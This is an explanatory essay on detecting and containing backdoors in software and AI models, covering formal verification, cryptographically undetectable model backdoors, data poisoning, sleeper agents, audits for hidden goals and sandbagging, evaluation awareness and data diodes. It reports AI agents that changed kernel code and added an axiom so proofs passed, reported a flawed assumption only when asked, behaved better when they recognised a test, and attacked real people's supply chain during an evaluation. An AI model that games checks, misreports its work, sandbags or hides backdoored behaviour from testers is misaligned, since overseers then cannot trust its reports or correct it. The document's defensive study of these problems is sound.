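A program can meet its specification and still leak data. Suppose the specification allows any values in the unused space at the end of each message. Code that fills this space with the user's encryption key would still meet the specification.

Noninterference is the property that secret data cannot affect what an outsider sees. Imagine running a program twice with the same public input p but with different secrets, s₁ and s₂. The program satisfies noninterference if the outsider sees the same output both times, so that out(p, s₁) = out(p, s₂) for every choice of p, s₁ and s₂. This program satisfies it:

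```
key = read_secret_key()
send(request)
```

This one does not:

```
key = read_secret_key()
send(key if request == 7319 else request)
```

The two programs behave identically unless the request is 7319, in which case the altered one sends the key. A black-box tester would have to try that number to see the difference. A noninterference checker can mark the key and everything computed from it as secret, then reject the altered program because a secret value can reach `send`. It would do so just as quickly if the trigger were a 64-bit number or a hash.

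The checker must also follow conditions, because a program that sends 1 if the key is odd and 0 if it is even reveals one bit of the key without sending the key itself. Careful marking catches this too, but it causes some false alarms. For instance, a checker that only follows marks will reject `send(key - key)`, which always sends zero. Rice's theorem implies that any tool that always gives an answer and never misses a leak must reject some harmless programs.

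Most useful programs also have to violate noninterference somewhere. A login screen reveals whether a password was right, and an encrypted message depends on the key. Someone has to list the permitted exceptions, and a vendor can try to hide a leak among them. In the Bavarian police's software, for example, a proof could show that data leaves only through authorised exports, but an authorised export might still contain too much. Noninterference covers only leaks. A backdoor that shuts down a telephone network may leak nothing, so ruling it out requires a different proof.

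### How AI changed the cost

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that verified software stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand. This kind of high-assurance software used to cost roughly $200 to $400 a line. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would change this. Language models' mistakes do little harm in this work, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.

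According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), earlier models such as GPT-4o completed only 38% of the proofs for a verified file system. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's coding agent could later complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage it.

By the summer of 2026, AI agents were verifying software that people use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that one system verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The system did not change the library's executable code, but it relied on top-level specifications and a trusted collection of mathematical facts that people had supplied. The verification does not cover the versions of the code written for processors' faster instructions.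 *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a cost of a few dollars a line for other cryptographic code.

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its kernel with AI agents:

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
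| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 25 person-years, including design and new tools | 102 days, including new tools |
| Start-up and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Noninterference | Proved, except for timing | Not proved |

The xv6 proof took a little over half a person-year, if both researchers worked on it throughout. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that crashed the system. But it doesn't cover noninterference, the property a buyer would most want against a backdoor that leaks data. The main theorem describes what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands. For other commands, it guarantees only that the kernel stays intact, so it might not rule out a secret command in the program that reads the user's typing.

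The researchers also had to do much of the thinking. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The agents were good at completing proofs but bad at finding the right abstractions, and they sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal.

Commercial products are thousands of times larger. At three dollars a line, verifying 30 million lines would cost $90 million, and the cost per line would probably rise with the size of the program because more parts can affect each other. Cryptographic code also has unusually clear specifications. For now, a buyer can reasonably ask for proofs of small, critical components but not of a whole telephone exchange.

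### When the specification is wrong or missing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may contain the backdoor. Code that faithfully implements Dual_EC, for example, would meet its specification. Trustworthy Systems accepts that users may expect seL4 to have properties that nobody has proved. However, a specification is usually shorter than the program, so more people can read it closely. Researchers can also prove properties of the specification itself, which forces them to write down every assumption.

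Most commercial software has no formal specification. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, partly worked around this by using fuzz harnesses, the small test programs that developers of open-source libraries often maintain to feed a fuzzer's inputs to the library. The companies turned 239 harnesses into theorems stating that the harness never crashes or misuses memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude then proved these theorems for the compiled code of 123 libraries, repairing hundreds of bugs in the process. Some of the bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

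These proofs help against deniable backdoors because they rule out buffer overflows in everything the test program does. They would not detect the altered sudo, which never crashes.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) shows with a small example how the proofs can miss even a memory error. A library lets programs read a block of data in pieces. It should limit each request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole block as the limit. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte block and then asks for another 40, the library returns the remaining 24 bytes and 16 more from neighbouring memory, which might contain a password. The library's fuzz harness reads only once, so the theorem about the harness is true even though the library still has the bug.

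A hostile vendor could write such a harness on purpose. Lim and colleagues propose a harness that can turn its input into any permitted sequence of calls to the library, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have released harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries. There is still no guarantee that a prover can complete these proofs, because it has to reason about call sequences of any length.

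Some software already has a specification in ordinary language. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Encryption and network protocols have such standards too, but a platform for searching police records does not. Its buyer could still specify the few things that matter most, such as a rule that only accounts on a certain list can gain administrator rights. Writing a few such rules is far easier than describing everything the product does, and the rules target backdoors directly.

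Even a good specification may cover only part of a product. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, writing over three million lines of proof. The binary they verified was a harness for one-to-one messaging, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it did not include all of Signal's library. The proof would not cover a backdoor in the app that copied each message before encryption.

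Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree in *The proof is in the spec* that specification is now the bottleneck. Keles (2026) thinks in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but still gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean such different things.

### Hardware and timing

Every proof about software assumes something about the machine that runs it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official description of the RISC-V processor design, on which their proof depends. They also compared their model of the machine with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Such comparisons can expose accidental errors, but a chip with a secret trigger would pass them for the same reasons that backdoored software passes tests.

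AI companies have begun to verify hardware designs as well. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions Harmonic, whose agent works on both hardware and software. A verified design would narrow the gap, though the factory could still make a chip that differs from it. If the software vendor does not make the hardware, the buyer can choose the machine independently. The vendor then cannot rely on a backdoor in the chip unless the chip maker helps.

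A program can also leak secrets through side channels, such as the time it takes to respond. For example, it could wait an extra millisecond before sending a message whenever the next bit of the key is 1. An eavesdropper who measured the delays of 256 messages would have a 256-bit key, even if the contents of the messages revealed nothing. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing.

Part of the remedy is to treat timing as something an outsider can observe. Cryptographers often write code in which the secret affects neither the order of instructions nor the memory addresses used, and tools can check this. This approach works well for small routines but is much harder to apply to a whole system, where programs share a processor and slow each other down. It also does not cover other physical signals, such as power consumption.

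### Accepting a proof from a suspected vendor

A buyer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof. Even if the vendor produces it with its own staff, machines and tools, the buyer can check it with an independent copy of the proof checker, so vendor control matters much less than it does in a test. The buyer still has to read the theorem and its assumptions, and confirm that the theorem is about the right binary.

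Mistakes by the agents in the xv6 project show how a vendor might cheat. One agent could not complete a proof because of a bug it had not noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. The theorem that files survive a crash was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

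A proof checker can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which would expose an extra axiom. It cannot determine whether a valid theorem is useful to the buyer, so someone who understands the product has to read the theorem's statement. That person does not need to read the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof behind it.

Another advantage of proofs about binaries is that they apply to exact files, which a buyer can compare with its own. The proof covers the compiler's output, so a backdoor inserted by the compiler would not escape it. Any update makes the proof obsolete, but agents repaired the xv6 proofs within several hours after each change to the kernel, so a vendor could in principle supply a new proof with every release.

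A proof about one binary does not cover another built from the same source. Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, so their work does not cover versions compiled for x86, which most servers and PCs use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) describes what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program of a common type. A buyer needs only the binary to check such a proof, so this approach might appeal to vendors that refuse to show their source code, although the proof may reveal a good deal about how the program works.

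## Does the same argument hold for AI models?

The argument also holds for AI models, and in one way it is stronger, because nobody can read a trained model the way experts can read an ordinary program. Cryptographers have proved that a vendor can hide a backdoor in certain simple models so well that even a tester with a complete copy has no feasible way to detect it. Testers do better against the cruder backdoors that researchers have planted in language models, particularly when testers can do more than ask the model questions.

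### Why a copy of a model is not its source code

A programmer wrote the rule that makes the altered sudo accept "let_me_in", and a reviewer can point to the line, but nobody writes a language model's rules this way. Its developers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. They run the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The weights determine almost all of the finished model's behaviour.

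One version of Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 950 years and reveal almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning and each behaviour depends on very many of them. Inspecting the weights is therefore closer to examining a binary that no tool can fully translate into readable instructions than to reviewing source code.

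The training data and the training program are closer to source code than the weights are, but vendors seldom release them in full. Even a tester who had both could not easily confirm that they produce the released weights, as a reproducible build can confirm that source code produces a released program. Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the calculations usually lead to different weights.

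Models that customers can download have two advantages over most commercial software. The first is that the weights are fixed files that change only when a customer replaces them, and customers can compare hashes to confirm that they all received the same ones. The second is that a model on a machine without a network connection can't send data to its maker, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out. Customers who use a model over the internet have neither advantage, because the vendor decides which version answers each request and can keep what they type without a backdoor.

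### How training can plant a backdoor

A model backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the model's weights. The model behaves as the attacker wishes when the input contains a particular trigger, and normally otherwise.

The usual way to plant a backdoor in a model is to poison its training data. The attacker adds examples in which a trigger precedes the unwanted behaviour and leaves the other examples normal, so the model learns both patterns. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

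An outsider might get 250 documents into a model's training data by posting them on the web. A vendor can add them at will, and so can anyone who modifies a published model and passes it on. Buyers may not know who has modified a model. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research showing that country-of-origin labels can obscure which earlier models a product was built from and what behaviour it inherited.

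The trigger can be a rare word, but Matsuoka also lists dates, political context, the name of a connected tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. A trigger that depends on a connected tool will never appear in an ordinary chat, so testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave as an agent.

### A backdoor that no feasible test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Its example is a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company can tell any applicant how to change a few insignificant digits of the requested amount to get the loan approved.

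The definition of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ one with a backdoor, and let A be a test that outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if |Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible for every feasible test A. "Feasible" means that the test runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version, A can only submit inputs and receive the model's outputs. In the white-box version, A also receives all the weights.

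The black-box construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can produce:

1. The vendor creates the two keys and keeps the private one.
2. It adds a part to the model that treats most of each input as a message and the least significant digits as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, this part takes over and gives whatever answer the vendor wants. Otherwise the original model answers.
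4. To trigger the backdoor, the vendor signs the message and puts the signature in those digits.

A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a digital signature to see any difference between a backdoored model and a clean one. The xz backdoor relied on the same protection. A tester who has the weights still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might notice that the model contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

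Their white-box construction has no extra part to notice. It applies to a small network that classifies an input x by the sign of this sum:

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Training sets only the w values, and the g values are supposed to stay random. In simplified form, the vendor chooses a small secret change k and draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input moves every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. To anyone who does not know k, the g values look like ordinary random numbers.

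| | Signature backdoor | Backdoor in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | Two simple types of network |
| Tester who can only query | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Tester with all the weights | May notice the signature checker, but cannot find a trigger | Cannot detect it |
| Tester who has seen one triggered input | Cannot make another | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |
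| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a statistical problem called sparse PCA, are hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with very many dimensions.

In the white-box case, the vendor tampers only with the random numbers. Even if a buyer specified the training data and verified that the vendor ran exactly the agreed program, the model would still contain a backdoor unless the buyer also controlled or verified the randomness.

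The white-box theorem does not cover today's language models, because their developers adjust all the weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the starting values can survive that training. They did show that a signature backdoor can survive further training, because any network can be converted into an equivalent one that standard training leaves unchanged. These results show what a capable vendor could do, but they are not evidence that any vendor has done it.

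### New algorithms and the theorem's assumptions

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many earlier results about hard problems had relied on. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that the proof came with a computer-checked version. Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster, but nobody has shown that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time.

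The refutation does not affect the undetectability theorems, because they assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. An algorithm can run much faster than exponential time and still be too slow for a tester to use. If n is 10,000, n³ is a trillion steps, while 2^√n is about 10³⁰. A proof that P equals NP would affect the theorems, because it would rule out one-way functions, but that question remains open. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard does not depend on the hypothesis either. It comes from a problem called planted clique, for which researchers have long known algorithms much faster than exponential.

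Faster algorithms could still force a vendor to use larger keys. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to work out how the new techniques might affect lattice problems. If the techniques carry over, the exponent in the running time shrinks by a factor that grows extremely slowly. For a problem of size one million, the factor is about four, ignoring constants. Smart does not claim a practical attack.

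A result from Anthropic bears more directly on the theorem's lattice assumption. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the company's AI found a quantum algorithm for two specially structured lattice problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE. Its running time is only slightly worse than polynomial, so Aaronson no longer considers these problems hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography. It also does not refute the backdoor theorem, which assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard. A fast algorithm for lattices in general would make that assumption false, and the theorem would no longer apply to the cosine network. The signature backdoor does not depend on the assumption, because it works with any signature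 scheme.

### Poisoned data leaves more to find

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through poisoned examples cannot have this cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples can teach a model which inputs are triggers, the same training can teach a tester's model. A tester with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule that identifies triggers. An attacker can't use poisoned examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

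Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the tester's rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Neither the attacker nor the tester did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. No setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the tester could not reconstruct.

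The tester needs examples of the trigger, though, and getting them is the main difficulty when nobody knows whether a backdoor exists. The proof also covers only attackers who tamper with the labels. A vendor can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Kaneko's result is therefore most reassuring about outsiders who poison a vendor's data.

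### Sleeper agents and trigger scanners

The best-known early experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the backdoor. Training a model not to misbehave on prompts that testers had found to cause misbehaviour taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

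Later that year, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier could detect when those models, which are now old, had been triggered by reading their internal activity. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, it identified the triggered one more than 99% of the time. This is useful for monitoring a model in use, but a tester who never enters the trigger has no suspicious activity to observe.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a Microsoft team led by Blake Bullwinkel, addressed that problem with a scanner that relies on models tending to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce training text, then looks for fragments that change the model's outputs and internal activity in a characteristic way. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed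 sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers for five of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code.

These results are better than most tools achieve on ordinary binaries, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The backdoors also used a fixed phrase as the trigger, and the team planted them by a method that leaves memorised examples behind. As with ROSA and LILY, a hostile vendor could test its backdoors against the scanner before release.

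### Auditing models with hidden goals

Some researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025 an Anthropic team led by Samuel Marks trained a model to exploit biases attributed to the systems that score models' answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The model did not reveal its hidden goal when asked.

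Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden goal. The three that received the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that fuller access helps, but only one team had less access, so the separate contributions of the weights and the data are unclear. Searching the training data was one of the successful methods, but a hostile vendor can remove incriminating documents before handing over the data.

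Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%, because different agents followed different leads.

More access to a model does not necessarily produce a better audit. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The AI agent that audited them did best with tools that only queried the audited model, with varied prompts generated by other models. Tools that examined the weights sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. The agent also had more difficulty uncovering hidden behaviour when the researchers had trained the model more thoroughly not to confess.

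Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a harder game in which one group trained some models to perform badly on certain tests on purpose, and another group tried to identify them. AISI published results for ten detection methods in December 2025, and none was reliable. Querying failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, and methods that read internal activity looked promising but did not transfer well to new cases. Training a suspect model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

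### Qwen3-Coder and the American contractor

In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that sells tools for removing unwanted behaviour from AI models, reported a possible trigger in Qwen3-Coder, a model that customers already use. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the test. Hirundo asked the model thousands of times for the same web service, in which users log in and store a secret, and changed only the description of the customer. It then attacked each working service with ready-made exploits.

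The attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for "a US defense contractor" and 59% of those for "a Chinese defense contractor", according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. That difference of 11 percentage points is a relative increase of 19%, the figure in Hirundo's headline. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than the comparison apps to let any user read everyone's secrets. Asking for secure code did not remove the American disadvantage.

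Hirundo requested 190 apps for each contractor. If both percentages refer to all 190, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. That is reasonable evidence of a difference, but it is weaker than "thousands of apps" suggests, and weaker still because Hirundo made several comparisons.

Other testers had found similar patterns. Booz Allen (2026), an American consulting firm, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. To set the customer, it changed only a phrase in the prompt, such as "a US federal agency", and it tried 27 combinations. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, and Qwen3-Coder's rate rose by 130%. Luria also cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code 27.2%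 of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% otherwise.

The difference between 130% and 19% for Qwen3-Coder suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Hirundo counted only flaws that an attack could exploit in a running app. Neither figure shows whether the behaviour is specific to Chinese models. A fair comparison would also require asking several American models to write code for Chinese contractors.

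The evidence does not establish intent. A vendor that wanted access to American systems would gain little from ordinary flaws that criminals could exploit with ready-made tools, and an 11-point shift is a weak trigger compared with planted backdoors that work nearly every time. The Chinese contractor's apps were also mostly insecure. But a small statistical bias towards common mistakes would work very well as a deniable backdoor, so the weakness of the shift does not rule out intent.

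Hirundo closed the gaps by changing the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests that the weaker code is connected with political training. The result fits an explanation CrowdStrike proposed for DeepSeek, that developers trained the model to respond negatively to certain topics and accidentally made its code worse as well. But the change would also have removed a deliberate bias learned in the same training. Hirundo calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", and it has a commercial interest in that reading because it sells the remedy.

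Matsuoka would class such a finding as security-relevant behaviour in a released product, where nobody has established malicious intent. Examples in Alibaba's training data that paired American customers with insecure code would be much better evidence of intent, as would records of somebody ordering those examples. An outsider with only the weights can measure the bias but not learn why it is there.

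### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because tests tend to look artificial and the training data includes many descriptions of them.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on models the institute had tested before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

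A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. It reported such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

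One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). At those rates, a developer whose tests were all recognisable to Fable 5.2 as tests would have measured only about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the added line. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

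A backdoored model could escape detection in the same way, by recognising when it is being tested. Suppose a series of tests would catch 90% of backdoored models that do not recognise the tests, but 80% of backdoored models do recognise them and behave well throughout. The tests then catch only 18% of backdoored models. If a model had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before the tests, passing them lowers that chance to about 8%.

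Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model recognised the test. In July 2026, during a cyber test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such conduct as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model writes about simulations. Good conduct in a suspected test deserves less weight, because the model may behave differently when it does not suspect one.

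Developers run most of these tests themselves and decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also rates as low the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a backdoor planted by an insider.

Outside reviewers have so far worked largely on the developer's terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on Anthropic's report, and that the company could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but METR still checked only the developer's reasoning, not the model.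 Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that evaluators need lasting, deep access inside the developer, partly to confirm that training never rewarded a model for subverting its developer's controls.

### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The US government has applied the hostile-vendor assumption to Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security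 risk.

Like the German warning about Kaspersky, this argument concerns what the vendor could do and doesn't require anyone to find a backdoor. It describes Anthropic's power correctly, because a company that trains a model can shape its behaviour in ways that a customer could not reliably detect, even with the weights.

But every AI developer has that power, so the power alone doesn't make one vendor riskier than another. The government also needs a reason to expect Anthropic to misuse it. The company's open insistence on limits is weak evidence of that, because a vendor planning secret sabotage would be better off accepting the contract without complaint. It is stronger evidence that Anthropic might openly refuse a particular use, which matters to an army but is not a backdoor.

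The courts have disagreed about the government's motives. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, and the ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

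## Can the harm be prevented when a backdoor cannot be ruled out?

A buyer can often limit what a backdoor could do without finding it. Many backdoors have to send data out or receive commands, and the buyer may be able to block the connection. If a backdoor could falsify a result, the buyer may be able to check the result without trusting the software. If neither is possible, the buyer can avoid suppliers it distrusts, as some governments now require.

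### An isolated data centre for Palantir's software

In 2025 the German state of Baden-Württemberg was preparing to use Palantir's police software under a contract that Bavaria had negotiated. The state parliament's interior committee heard from Michael Waidner, whose institute, Fraunhofer SIT, had reviewed the source code for Bavaria and found no unauthorised outflow of data. His main argument, which did not depend on the code, was that the police could run Palantir's system, or any other, so that no data could leave, according to the transcript in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (2025).

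In the set-up he described, the servers are in a police data centre, not in a cloud or abroad. The police copy their databases onto them and do the maintenance themselves. Palantir has no remote access, and the software sends nothing back to the company. Updates arrive on a disc or through a data diode.

A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A transmitter on the outside sends light signals to a sensor on the inside, and the inside has no transmitter to send anything back. A firewall can also block outgoing traffic, but it is usually a program on a two-way connection, so a mistake or a backdoor in the firewall could let data out.

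A computer that misses part of an ordinary download requests it again. It cannot do so through a diode, because traffic flows only one way, so the sender has to repeat everything in advance. If one packet of data in a thousand gets lost at random and the sender transmits each packet three times, the chance of losing all three copies of a given packet is one in a billion.

A diode protects much better than a code review against a backdoor that sends data to an outside server. It works however well the vendor has hidden the backdoor, and it still works after an unreviewed update. Waidner concluded that with a diode in place, the US CLOUD Act, which can oblige American companies to hand over even data stored abroad, would have nothing to apply to.

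However, a diode that stops data from leaving still allows triggers to enter. The vendor could put one in an update, or an outsider could get an agreed phrase into the police records by filing a complaint that contains it. If outside commands are a greater concern than leaks at a power station, the operator can install the diode the other way round, so that readings go out and nothing comes in. A telephone network cannot use a diode in either direction for its main job because it has to carry traffic both ways.

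### What isolation does not stop

A backdoor that hides one person from all search results does not need an outside connection. The police could repeat a random sample of searches by hand in the original databases. This might expose a fault that affects many searches, but it would probably miss one that hides a single suspect.

A backdoor needs only a clock to sabotage the system on a set date. Testers can set the clock forward on a spare copy of the system, but the software may be able to work out the true date from the newest police records. Isolation does limit the damage, because the platform works on copies of the databases. A backdoor that erased those copies would leave the originals intact, though the police would lose their search tool, perhaps during an emergency.

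Waidner regarded loss of service as the main remaining risk, and it can happen without a backdoor. A vendor might go bankrupt, or an American vendor might stop supplying updates to Germany, and the police could not safely run the system for long without updates.

A backdoor could also use a covert channel, which passes information through something not designed for communication. In 2017 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a computer leak data by blinking its hard-drive light at up to 4,000 bits per second, fast enough to send a megabyte in about half an hour. That attack needs a camera with a view of the light, so a locked room without windows or cameras defeats it.

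Search results are harder to block because officers send queries from the police network, so the answers have to leave the isolated servers. Ten equally relevant results can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so a backdoor could encode 21 bits in the order it chooses. About a dozen exported reports could therefore contain a 256-bit encryption key without a visible error. An accomplice would still have to obtain the reports, for example from court files, and this channel is far too slow to copy a whole database. Noninterference, the property that secrets cannot affect what an outsider sees, would rule out this leak, but a search tool cannot satisfy it because its output has to depend on secret records.

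Waidner acknowledged that his argument requires the whole police network to be secure. He added that if it were not, the police would have a bigger problem than a vendor's access to one system.

### The sceptics at the hearing

The head of the state's lawyers' association, Professor Kothe, accepted that experts had checked the original version. But he pointed out that no software runs for five years without updates, and said he did not know how the police would handle them because the contract was not public. He was unconvinced when Waidner explained the diode. He later agreed that physical separation would work, but said he had heard that Palantir employees installed updates at other authorities.

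Sascha Binder, an opposition member of parliament, also said that many Palantir employees worked at police servers in other states. Someone with physical access to a server can bypass a diode by copying data to a memory stick. The police chief Thomas Berger answered that the Palantir employees had to pass the same security vetting as police staff. When asked, he said he could not rule out that one of them had been compromised, but that he could not rule it out for his own employees either.

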